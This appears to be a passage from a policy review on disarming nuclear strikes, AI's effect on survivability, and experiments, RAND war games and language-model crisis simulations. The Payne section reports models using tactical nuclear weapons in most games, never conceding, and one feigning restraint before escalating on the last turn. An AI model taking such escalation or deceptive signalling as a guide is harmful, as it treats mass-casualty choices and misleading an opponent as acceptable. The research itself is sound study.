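A missile defense might also grow suddenly after years of slow work. Fetter noticed that once a country has developed and tested a limited system, expanding it mostly requires making more interceptors. The interceptors proposed in the early 1990s were so light that about a dozen large rockets could have put 1,000 of them into orbit. A rocket able to carry 100 tonnes of them would need only one or two launches. B would then get its warning from A's factories and launch sites, because it could tell little from the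 number of interceptors already in orbit about how many A could have a few months later.

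## Technical studies of whether a disarming strike can be completed

Whether even a good missile defense would be enough depends on how many weapons survive a first strike. Analysts have estimated that number for several countries, but their results differ greatly, largely because they make different assumptions about warning, alert levels and how well an attacker can find mobile weapons.

### The last few targets

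Suppose B keeps its weapons in 300 places and A has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independent of the others. On average, three survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. If A's chance against each target is 99.9 percent, its chance of destroying them all is about 74 percent. To be 99 percent sure of destroying them all, A would need a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 30,000 per target.

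A's chance of destroying each target depends on every step from finding it to hitting it. Suppose A must find a launcher, track it, deliver a working weapon and hit the right spot, and each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time. A's chance of destroying one target is then 99.6 percent, and its chance of destroying all 300 drops from 74 percent to 30 percent.

Real failures often share a cause. Suppose the whole attack depends on one piece of software that works 99 times in 100, and otherwise the attack fails entirely. Three targets still survive on average, but A now has a 99 percent chance of destroying every target and a 1 percent chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors is therefore a poor guide to the chance of complete success. Shared failures also limit what A can gain by using more weapons. If one warhead misses because A has the wrong location, a second one aimed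 at the same place will miss too.

B's forces can also share a weakness. Suppose B relies on silos, trucks and submarines, and A has an even chance of learning to defeat each type. A has a one-in-eight chance of learning to defeat all three if the problems are independent, but a one-in-two chance if a single discovery would defeat them all.

How many surviving weapons A would tolerate is a political question. Winter-Levy described two views to 80,000 Hours. Many academics think destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the rest could still devastate the United States. The "damage limitation" school, which has long guided American policy, sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. A government that held the second view might attack without a splendid first-strike capability, especially if it already expected a nuclear war.

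### Accuracy, sensors and shrinking arsenals

Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that new technology was making it harder to protect nuclear weapons by hiding them or keeping them in reinforced silos, while arms reductions left fewer weapons for an attacker to destroy. "Counterforce" means attacks on an enemy's nuclear forces.

The strongest evidence in the Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* concerns silos. The brief reports that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and that better guidance had raised this to about 90 percent by 2017. If misses are independent, an attacker would need 49 warheads per silo at the 1985 rate to be 99 percent sure of destroying it, and two at the 2017 rate. It would need more if misses shared a cause.

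Lieber and Press use a force of 200 silos as an example of a large arsenal that a plausible strike could eliminate. On the same assumption of independent misses, two warheads per silo would leave two silos on average, with a 13 percent chance of leaving none. Three per silo would raise that chance to 82 percent. The attack would then take 600 warheads, a small part of the American stockpile, which Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate at about 3,700 in *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*. But these figures matter only if B's missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive, either because A can prevent launch on warning or because B chooses to wait.

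The evidence on hidden weapons is weaker. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press argue that better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, along with faster data processing, have since made hiding harder. They also point out that the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine at times during the Cold War. Winter-Levy judges that the US Navy never came close to enabling a splendid first strike. That may still be right, because such a strike would also have had to destroy the submarines in port and the Soviet missiles on land.

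Cutting nuclear arsenals can make a disarming strike easier. If A has a 99 percent chance of destroying each target, it has a 5 percent chance of destroying all of 300 targets but a 37 percent chance of destroying all of 100. Lieber and Press therefore thought that further arms reductions could be destabilizing. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues continued the dispute in *New Era or New Error?* (2019), and Lieber and Press replied. Even Lieber and Press accept that a country can still deploy survivable forces. They expect the strongest countries to do so, but think weaker ones with small arsenals will struggle.

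Two operations in June 2025 also provide mixed evidence. Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 of Iran's mobile missile launchers, about a third of the total, and Ukraine used drones hidden in cargo trucks to hit about 40 Russian aircraft, including nuclear-capable bombers. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* treats both as signs that mobile forces are becoming harder to protect. But both attackers had prepared for a long time and achieved surprise, and Israel still left about two thirds of Iran's launchers. Destroying a third was enough to blunt Iran's attacks with conventional missiles, but if the missiles had been nuclear, leaving the rest would have been a catastrophic failure.

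### How much of China's force would survive

China's arsenal provides a better test than Russia's because it is much smaller. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put Russia's usable stockpile at about 4,400 warheads and China's at about 620 in January 2026. Rethink Priorities' older *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* estimated that between about 450 and 1,240 Russian warheads would survive. Russia's forces have changed since then, but an attacker would have to leave far fewer warheads intact than that to disarm it.

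For decades China accepted much less certainty. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu calls its approach "first strike uncertainty." China did not need to guarantee retaliation as long as no attacker could be confident of destroying its whole nuclear arsenal, although the uncertainty had to be high enough to deter. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modeled Chinese retaliation against the Soviet Union in 1984 and against the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found it far from assured in every case. He concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low. The record only partly supports this conclusion, because nobody knows how much the Soviet Union or the United States wanted to attack in those years.

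Wu (2019) thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level. But that level was low, and a later CSIS study found that China's huge building program had not raised it much. CSIS applied Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and to a larger force it might have in 2035. It expected none of China's silos to survive an American strike in 2025, and at most two or three to survive in 2035 if half the missiles carried warheads in peacetime.

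The CSIS results for mobile missiles depend heavily on whether China has warning. On an ordinary day, most of the launchers are in known garrisons, and very few would survive. On high alert, they would disperse to underground sites. Even then, if American surveillance keeps improving, CSIS calculates that a strike in the 2030s could leave at most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads. China could still devastate American cities with these 425-kiloton warheads, but an ambitious missile defense might have a chance of stopping an attack of that size.

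These calculations leave out much of what would make a real attack difficult. China could launch its silo missiles on warning, though CSIS counted only three Chinese early-warning satellites. The study also largely discounts China's missile submarines because they are far noisier than American ones and would probably have to stay near home, out of range of most of the United States. It assumes that Washington would have to keep half its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, and concludes that an attack on China would use up too many of the rest. The study describes the mission as very difficult even though it calculates that few Chinese weapons would survive.

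Kristensen, Korda and colleagues think that in peacetime China stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers (*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, 2026). A surprise attack might therefore catch most launchers unarmed. But an attacker would also have to destroy the stored warheads, or China could fit them to surviving missiles later. Participants in two 2022 tabletop exercises judged that China's larger and more varied arsenal was more survivable (Prawdzik, *Wargame Report*, 2023). That judgment is compatible with the CSIS numbers if "more survivable" means a rise from very few surviving weapons to a few dozen.

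### How AI could help the attacker

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that cost rather than physics has prevented disarming strikes. An attacker would have to prevent its rival from launching on warning, find every submarine and mobile launcher, destroy the silos and intercept any remaining missiles. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford to work on all these problems at once, while its rival's costs would remain the same.

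He bases this on the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and finance, legal work and other overheads take 21 to 22 percent. Most of the work in these two categories is office work that AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes to building and launching, which includes physical labor and parts.

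These figures alone don't account for a tenfold cost reduction. Even if research and overheads cost nothing, the companies' total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. To reach a factor of ten, the cost of building and launching would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale's partial answer is that parts are expensive for the same reasons. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference is engineering and testing. He also expects larger savings in defense, where security rules and paperwork add to costs.

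A tenfold cost reduction might not be enough for missile defense either. In Pimpale's illustration, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million. He then imagines interceptors at $100,000, a hundredfold reduction. After a tenfold reduction, an interceptor would cost as much as the missile. The richer side might still win at that price, but it could not outspend its rival as cheaply as it could with $100,000 interceptors.

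Pimpale's cheaper hardware would be most useful against mobile forces. He suggests that a large group of radar satellites could look for the faint wakes of submarines and also find trucks on land. Laser sensors might detect submarines in shallower water in clear weather. Neither would follow a submarine continuously, so A would also need many underwater drones. If the same satellites could find both submarines and trucks, having both would protect B less.

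Scientific progress could matter more than lower prices. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, sensing would reach the level otherwise expected around 2130. The last American Columbia-class submarine would not yet have made its first deployment in 2040, and its planned retirement is about fifty years before 2130. An attacker can add new sensors every year, but a navy keeps a submarine for decades and can make only limited changes to its hull and engines.

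This is a thought experiment, and Pruet and colleagues stress how little anyone knows about AI's effect on science. Ten times as much research also doesn't mean detecting submarines from ten times as far away. But some of the possible advances are specific, such as materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, which could make very sensitive magnetic detectors practical at sea. By February 2026, AI had shown some promise in the search for such materials, but no breakthrough had been confirmed.

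### What better computing may not fix

Fearon doubts that any of this would make a disarming strike reliable. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he writes that thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work at almost the same time, in an operation that nobody can rehearse against the real target. Winter-Levy adds that the same problem applies to cyberattacks on a rival's command network. An attacker can practice on a model of the network, but the model is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of the real one, which the rival keeps closely guarded.

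Running 100 realistic trials without a failure would not establish that A's chance of destroying each target is at least 99.9 percent. If the true chance is 99 percent, A would still get 100 successes in a row 37 percent of the time, but its chance of destroying all 300 targets would be only 5 percent. By a rough calculation, A would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000, and about 90,000 to be equally confident that it is below one in 30,000.

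A could test some parts of the system, for instance by tracking B's submarines in peacetime and checking its predictions when the submarines returned to port. That would give A many trials of the search but none of a simultaneous attack, and B might behave quite differently in a war. AI could improve simulations of the parts A couldn't test, but Fearon points out that without real test data it would be very hard to know whether the forecasts had become better or just more misleading.

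A also has to combine the data by deciding which radar images, sounds and intercepted signals come from the same submarine or truck. If two sensors each detect 20 objects, there are over two quintillion ways to pair the detections. Computers can quickly find the best match between two sensors, but no known method is fast in every case for three or more. According to Fearon, the RAND researcher Edward Geist argued in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that a splendid first strike would require solving versions of this matching problem that no computer could handle, however advanced.

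Results of this kind usually concern the hardest cases, and approximate methods often do well on ordinary ones. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that he didn't know if he would go as far as Geist. Still, an approximate answer good enough for air traffic control may not be good enough for A, which needs to find every launcher. B can also try to make its case one of the hard ones.

Decoys are the simplest way to do that. Suppose B has 100 launchers and 400 decoys, and A correctly recognizes a real launcher 99 percent of the time. A has only a 37 percent chance of recognizing all 100. A could attack all 500 objects instead, but would need five times as many weapons. Geist thinks AI will also help the side that is hiding, by designing better deceptions. Some decoys can still be fairly crude. Winter-Levy mentions loudspeakers that play recorded submarine noise.

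Following Pimpale's argument, A could respond by building enough cheap weapons to attack everything. That might work against decoys that cost more than the weapons aimed at them. But faster design with AI can't produce plutonium, so A would need conventional weapons for many of the targets, and those weapons might not be able to reach or destroy every target.

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Modern submarines are also so quiet that they have occasionally collided underwater. Underwater drones have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing themselves, and A would have to put some of them in waters that B defends. Winter-Levy cited a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 more years. Pimpale expects AI to improve the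 drones considerably. Stefanick's forecast also assumes that undersea science will keep advancing at about its present pace, which Pruet and colleagues question.

Fearon also emphasizes chance. If a commander chooses a truck's next hiding place by flipping a coin, an attacker can't predict it, however good its intelligence. This protects B against an attacker that has to guess, but not against one that watches the truck all the way there. Much of the disagreement about AI and mobile missiles is about whether A could ever watch all the trucks without interruption.

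Finally, B could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Fearon suggests that a frightened state might hide them in orbit, on the seabed or inside its rival's territory. He also reports a colleague's idea of moving missile submarines into large inland lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia, where an enemy navy couldn't follow. Treaties ban nuclear weapons in orbit and on most of the seabed, and a state that hid a bomb in a rival's country might well start the war it hoped to deter. So these options make it less certain that A could win without nuclear retaliation, but they don't make anyone much safer.

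The objections are strongest against the claim that AI would let a state disarm Russia, or any other well-prepared rival, with near certainty. They are weaker for a country with a few dozen launchers, and they all depend on the targeted country having time to use its defenses.

### Construction and response

80,000 Hours' guests disagree with Pimpale more about physics than about time. Winter-Levy says the critical question is how quickly the leader turns AI progress into a military advantage compared with how quickly its rival adapts. The relative speed of the two differs a lot among the parts of a disarming system.

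| Part of A's system | What A has to build | Can B see it coming? | A fairly quick answer for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better analysis of existing intelligence | Software and computing power | Hardly | New movement patterns, more decoys |
| Radar satellites | Factories and many launches | Yes | Netting, dummy launchers |
| Underwater drones and sensors | Factories, ships and bases | Partly | Patrols in defended waters, recorded noise |
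| More accurate missiles | New guidance and flight tests | Partly | Fewer missiles in silos, launch on warning |
| Interceptors in orbit | Factories and many launches | Yes | More warheads and decoys |

Winter-Levy worries most about software. The United States probably already collects more images and signals than its analysts can study. If AI suddenly let it find most Chinese mobile launchers in that data, Beijing might not know for months or years, and until then it would have no reason to respond or attack. Hidden progress therefore increases A's opportunity and reduces B's.

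Hardware is slower, even for rich countries. The new American land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost, according to Kristensen and Korda. The first Columbia-class submarine is about 17 months late, and Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late. AI could shorten some of these delays. Sentinel's problems came partly from poor contractor performance and unrealistic planning, which are failures in office work that Pimpale expects AI to take over. Even then, A would have to train crews, change its plans and persuade its own government to trust the result. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it.

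B faces the same obstacles when it builds new weapons. China's stockpile grew by only about 20 warheads in 2025. The Pentagon still expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030, which would require adding nearly 100 a year. Kristensen and colleagues think China has enough plutonium and enriched uranium for about 1,000 warheads, but would have to produce more to go far beyond that. Existing material therefore limits a rapid build-up for several years, after which further growth depends on new reactors and reprocessing plants.

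Outsiders are also poor at predicting how fast a rival will build. In 1984, American military intelligence projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. A 1999 study projected over 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s. If A makes a similar mistake about B's decoys, it could misjudge whether its own system will ever be complete.

The difference between the speed of A's progress and the speed of B's countermeasures matters more than either speed alone. Suppose 100 of B's launchers would survive an attack today, and A's progress keeps halving that number while B's countermeasures keep doubling it.

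| A's progress halves it every | B's response doubles it every | Survivors after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 years | 100 |
| 1 year | 2 years | 25 |
| 6 months | 2 years | About 2 |
| 6 months | 6 months | 100 |
| 6 months | 6 months, starting two years late | About 6 |

Very fast progress by A is harmless in this example if B responds just as fast from the start. If B notices two years late, it never recovers, even though it then keeps pace with A. Real responses would be less regular, since B can put up netting within weeks but can't double its submarine fleet every six months.

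B could use cheap countermeasures to protect itself for a while without matching A's research. Pimpale accepts that a larger arsenal would work in the short term, but thinks it would fail once each new silo cost B more to build than it cost A to defeat. If he is right, B would gain time to catch up in AI or negotiate, but not lasting safety.

The quickest countermeasures require no construction. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) think nuclear arsenals may resist AI fairly well, partly because the weapons use simple technology and have no connection to outside networks. But they warn that a threatened government could give more officers the authority to launch, or install systems that fire automatically unless someone regularly cancels the order. Such steps would make retaliation after a real attack more likely, but they would also increase the risk of accidental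 war. Winter-Levy has similar concerns about launchers that drive faster and submarines that communicate less often.

### Real and imagined capabilities

A government acts on its beliefs about survivability, which may be wrong. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on leaders' expectations about the technology, regardless of what it can really do. The worst error for A would be to believe that a strike will work when it won't. Lalwani doubts that a president would readily trust an AI system to locate every Chinese nuclear weapon. But a long series of correct predictions in peacetime could make such a system look much more reliable than it would be in a war. Fearon thinks a premeditated attack is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

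B can make the opposite mistake and think that A is about to disarm it when A is far from able to. This fear could lead B to shorten its decision times or rely more on launch on warning, and might give it a motive to attack A's project. Pimpale expects such pressures years before anyone completes the hardware. Conversely, Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to act early if it believes it has time to respond, so even if mistaken, that belief could help keep the peace for a while.

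The two sides may also assess the same forces differently. In *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*, Liu reports that Wang Xiangsui, a retired Chinese colonel, said missile tunnels and other defenses had given China a credible second strike. The CSIS calculation suggests that an American planner could rate China's chances of retaliating much lower. If Chinese leaders share Wang's confidence, they have less reason to attack early, but their confidence won't deter an American government that doubts China could retaliate.

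China would therefore need to convince Washington that its weapons can survive while keeping their locations secret, which is hard. On July 6, 2026, it fired a missile, which analysts believe was a JL-2, more than 7,200 kilometers from a submarine into the Pacific. The test showed that the missile works at long range, but not that the submarine could stay hidden long enough to fire it in a war.

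## Experiments, war games and simulations

Governments that feel threatened by a rival's unfinished weapon act on beliefs they can't test, and archives rarely show what they would have done if one of those beliefs had been different. Researchers have tried changing one condition while holding the others fixed, in experiments with students playing for small sums and with language models playing heads of state. RAND has also run exercises in which people play senior American officials. None of these players faced the consequences of a real war, so the results are better evidence about what makes an attack more tempting than about how often a real government would attack.

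### Bargaining while power shifts

Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), turned Fearon's model of preventive war into a game for 72 students. On each turn, player A offered player B a share of one dollar, and B accepted or fought. A fight cost each of them 20 cents, and the winner took the whole dollar on that turn and every later one. A's chance of winning was 30 percent on the first turn and 70 percent after that. The chance that the game would continue after each turn was 30 percent for half of the students and 70 percent for the other half. With the higher chance, B could expect a longer period of weakness.

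In theory, B should accept a first offer of 73 cents in the short version and reject every first offer in the long one. After some practice, the students moved partway toward this, rejecting 61 percent of first offers of 70 cents or more in the long version and 35 percent in the short one. For first offers of every size, the rates were 63 percent and 51 percent, a difference that could be chance and that did not appear before the students had practiced.

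A longer game also makes fighting cheaper relative to the prize. The two players' costs total 40 cents, compared with an expected prize of $1.43 in the short version and $3.33 in the long one. Some students may have fought more readily for that reason, without thinking much about their future weakness.

Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested the idea more directly with 470 students in Nanjing. Their game has two stages, each with 10 tokens to divide. Player A makes an offer in each stage, and player B either accepts or fights for all 20 tokens. Fighting costs each player 5 tokens. B has an 80 percent chance of winning in the first stage but only 30 percent in the second. An immediate fight is therefore worth 11 tokens to B on average. A can't offer more than 10 in the first stage and has no reason to offer anything in the second, so B should always attack at once. Six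 other versions of the game each changed one feature.

| Version | Should B attack at once, in theory? | How often B did | How often B did after an offer of all 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | Yes | 57% | 47% |
| B's first-stage chance of winning is 70% | No | 41% | 25% |
| A must keep its promise about the second stage | No | 44% | – |
| Players exchange messages for two minutes first | Yes | 29% | 23% |
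| The same two players meet in all 20 rounds | Yes | 37% | 33% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | Yes | 72% | 65% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | No | 27% | 8% |

Players who feared the second stage were right to, because A's average offer there in the basic game was less than half a token out of 10. A could announce a more generous plan beforehand, but B ignored these announcements when nothing forced A to follow through.

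The second row is weaker evidence than it looks, because reducing B's chance of winning in the first stage from 80 to 70 percent makes the shift in power smaller but also makes an immediate fight less attractive to a player who ignores the future. Binding promises leave B's odds unchanged, and they reduced attacks from 57 to 44 percent, so the commitment problem does seem to cause some of the fighting, though far from all of it. They did not increase A's earnings. In 42 percent of cases A promised less than the 11 tokens that should have satisfied B, and at other times it promised more than it needed to.

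Nonbinding messages reduced attacks more than binding promises did. Many pairs that could exchange messages settled on an even split in both stages. After a first offer of 5 tokens, B attacked 31 percent of the time with messages and 66 percent without them. A's average earnings rose from 3.7 to 6.4 tokens with messages, and B's did not fall.

The amount that fighting destroyed had the largest effect. It ranged from a tenth of the 20 tokens to nine tenths, and at nine tenths attacks had nearly disappeared by the later rounds. Even then, B often turned down offers of less than 10 tokens that would have left it better off than fighting, apparently because it wanted an equal share. A nuclear war could destroy more than everything in dispute, which is beyond the range that Abbink and colleagues tested. But a state that trusted its own disarming capability would expect to lose little in a war,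 and generous offers did least to prevent fighting when the losses were small.

### Attacking out of fear

In these bargaining games only B can attack, so B never attacks out of fear of being hit first. Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, studied that fear with a game in which two players build up earnings over many rounds and either can "deactivate" the other. Deactivation resembles a disarming strike because the victim loses everything it has earned, earns much less afterwards and can't hit back. They ran four versions of the game to separate spite, fear of the other player's spite, and trust. They found no pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it, and they were much less hostile when they trusted each other.

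*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) reduces the problem to one decision. Two strangers each have a limited time to press a red button on a screen. If neither presses it, both receive the highest possible payment. If one presses first, that player loses some money, and the other loses more and can no longer press. Pressing therefore benefits a player only if the other was going to press. A significant proportion of participants still pressed the button.

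Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes these attacks as self-defense against someone who had no reasonable motive to attack. It's debatable how unreasonable the fear was, since many players pressed the button. For example, if being attacked cost ten times as much as pressing, Schelling's rule would justify pressing once more than about a tenth of players were nervous enough to do it.

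Some participants might press the red button to attack just because it is there, or because they want to hurt someone. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017), a follow-up with 176 participants, found that fear, but not spite, promoted attacks. People also attacked members of their own group as often as outsiders. But the experimenters had formed the groups on trivial grounds, so this finding hardly applies to governments that have been hostile to each other for decades.

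The danger in all of these games is immediate, so they are about preemption. They are most relevant to the last part of B's window, when A's system nearly works and B has to consider that A might use it soon.

### From students to leaders

A fight in the basic Nanjing game cost each player one yuan, or about 15 US cents. Abbink and colleagues acknowledge that losing a few yuan is not like losing hundreds of millions of lives in a war between the United States and China. Larger stakes might make leaders more cautious about fighting, but might also make them more afraid of what a stronger rival would do to them, and a game with such small stakes can't show which effect would be greater.

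The attack rates among Tingley's students don't transfer to governments, but the direction of the effects might. Tingley sees no reason for experienced decision-makers to be less affected than students by the prospect of a long future. He says they might attack more often overall, because his students were mostly liberal and conservatives tend to support preventive action more.

Practice brought Tingley's students closer to the theory's predictions, and teaching may have done the same. He ran the long version with a game theory class in which some students had already heard a lecture on repeated games. The students who had heard it made higher offers. They also seemed about 9 percent more likely to reject a first offer, but the margin of error included no effect. It would be a stretch to conclude that experienced leaders behave like practiced students, because the students played the same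 game many times and no leader has been through twenty nuclear crises.

Leaders also decide in groups. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) had individuals and groups of three play the red-button game against each other, because earlier research had found that people become greedier when they belong to a group and more fearful when they face one. Two cabinets might therefore be more likely to attack each other than two students. But advisers can also recommend restraint, as President Johnson's did over China's bomb in 1964.

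### RAND's exercises on artificial general intelligence

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises put people closer to the real decision, though researchers have less control over what influences them. RAND says participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president, in a meeting led by someone acting as national security adviser. They work out what a crisis means for national security, discuss options their staffs present and recommend a course of action.

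*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, players read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, they learned that a leading American company had crossed a performance threshold it claimed was AGI and wanted direct government support. The United States thus appeared to be falling behind in the first turn and possibly ahead in the second.

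Players who thought that AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first recommended more aggressive responses. They more seriously considered options that could help American AI development but destabilize relations with China, and their recommendations would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Other players worried more about AI's threat to humanity than about falling behind, and were willing to give up some advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing.

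"Aggressive" is a broad term here. The actions that Predd and colleagues list among their main findings are countering China's progress and speeding up American work, which are much milder than bombing a data center. The players also came to the game with their own beliefs about AGI. Someone who already distrusts China may be more likely both to believe in a first-mover advantage and to favor a hard line, even if the belief doesn't cause the recommendation. RAND could test this by telling half the groups that experts expect any lead to fade within a year.

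The players recognized that they had to judge whether the claims behind China's timetable and the American company's announcement were true. They wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give a durable advantage. A real government with such doubts might wait for better information, or it might act early in case the worst reports were right. Because everyone played an American official, the exercise can't show how Beijing would have interpreted their choices or whether each side's fear would have increased the other's.

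RAND has designed other scenarios in the series, including Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, which it has run four times. Girven, writing for RAND, presents the series as a way to bring structured feedback into a still largely speculative area of policy. That aim is modest and sensible for a few meetings about a technology whose effects the participants disagree about.

### Language models in nuclear crises

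In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used language models as players, which made it practical to run long games and record every player's reasoning. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident, and the opponent could not tell that it had done so.

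Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred only three times. Gemini chose it once, and simulated accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen somewhat less severe options. Two of the three wars happened in a scenario about fear of a first strike, and the third in one about a regime's survival.

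Twelve of the games had a deadline, after which the side that was behind would lose. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in all of its games with deadlines but in only 17 percent of its open-ended games. Against the other models, it won six of eight games with deadlines and lost all four open-ended ones. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose an expanded nuclear campaign on the last turn, when Gemini expected a conventional mobilization. In another, Claude was far ahead with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's earlier failure to carry out a nuclear threat as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. If B behaved like this, it would tolerate A's project for years and attack just before A completed it, and A might mistake B's patience for acceptance.

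The evidence that deadlines generally increase escalation is weaker than these games suggest. Claude escalated to about the same level with and without a deadline, so much of the contrast comes from one other model. Payne points out that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the two. The games also end at the deadline, so a model that uses nuclear weapons on the last turn doesn't have to govern a ruined country afterward.

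The models had eight ways to give ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, but no model used any of them in any game. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting line, which made up about 7 percent of their choices.

### What the models learned from strategists

The text that language models learn from very likely includes much of what strategists have written about nuclear crises. Payne also based the menu of actions on Kahn's escalation ladder. In one game, Claude defended a sharp escalation by writing, "As the declining hegemon, accepting their territorial gains would trigger cascade effects globally." A Cold War strategist could have written that sentence. It may reflect a real weighing of the position or only reproduce how people write about such positions. A model that follows Schelling's logic may have learned it from Schelling, so its behavior is weak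 evidence that human leaders would follow the same logic.

The same training could distort how often the models escalate. Histories and novels give more space to crises that escalated than to those that subsided. Developers then train their models further to be helpful and avoid harm, which might make them escalate less, though Payne's results show little sign of this. The three models probably learned from much of the same text, so they can't represent three independent governments. They also have no families at risk and don't answer to voters.

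Payne cites work by Lamparth and colleagues, who compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. Payne argues that such simulations are useful for strategic analysis only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning.

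Leo Keay objects that Payne's scenarios are too abstract to reveal much about real escalation. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary published by the British defense institute RUSI, he describes simulations of more concrete conflicts, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. He gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, had it weigh escalation against restraint, and repeated this hundreds of times. A side usually turned to nuclear weapons when it was about to lose the regional war, well before its survival as a state was in danger. Nuclear use generally stayed limited, and most runs ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

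The rules may explain much of the difference in endings. All of Payne's games had a winner, because any game without a knockout went to the side with the better final position. A player who was behind near the end therefore had a strong reason to gamble. Keay's simulations could end without a winner, so a losing side could hope for something better than defeat without using its largest weapons.

Keay reports that exercises with human players led him to similar conclusions. The Heritage Foundation (2026) describes what seems to be the same or closely related research, an exercise called Azure Dragon about a war over Taiwan. It trained a single language model on data from the tabletop exercise, then used the model to test and extend the exercise's findings. A model that has learned from the players' decisions is likely to agree with them, so their agreement is weaker support than if the people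 and the model had reached the conclusions separately.

### Where the results agree and where they clash

Players in all three kinds of study tended to be more aggressive when they expected their position to get worse, but the studies created that expectation in different ways. The bargaining games come closest to B's situation, because B is still strong but fears the peace it will have to accept later. RAND's players feared losing a race. GPT-5.2 in its deadline games and the losing sides in Keay's simulations were already close to defeat and had little left to protect, unlike B in year 2 or year 5 of the running example. The simulations are therefore evidence about how desperate players act, and only the bargaining games test the preventive motive by itself.

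The students and the language models responded differently to the prospect of losses from fighting. Raising the cost of a fight nearly ended attacks among the Nanjing students, while Payne's models used nuclear weapons in most games against opponents that could retaliate with their own. The students lost real money each time they fought, though only 15 cents, and had 20 rounds to learn from it. Payne's models lost nothing that carried over to the next game. The students are probably the better guide to how such losses affect decisions to attack.

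The studies also seem to disagree about whether dealing with the same rival for a long time brings peace. A longer future made Tingley's students fight more, whereas playing the same partner repeatedly made the Nanjing students fight less. The results differ because Tingley's B stays weak after power shifts, while each new round in Nanjing restored B's 80 percent chance of winning. The Nanjing A therefore had a reason to protect its reputation, and B had another chance to punish bad behavior. A state that has lost its ability to retaliate might not get another chance, so Tingley's game is more realistic for a disarming system, unless B can rebuild its forces as it does by year 11.

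Communication helped the Nanjing students, but threats in Payne's games provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. The students could propose a fair division in their own words, while Payne's models signaled what they would do next in a confrontation and had few ways to suggest a settlement.

Most of these designs also leave out decoys and concealment, which rivals have used in response to missile defenses. The Nanjing students who played B could only accept an offer or fight, and participants in the red-button game could only press or wait. Attack rates would probably have been lower if players could also have bought decoys or hidden their tokens.

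## Expert judgment on attack in a race for advanced AI

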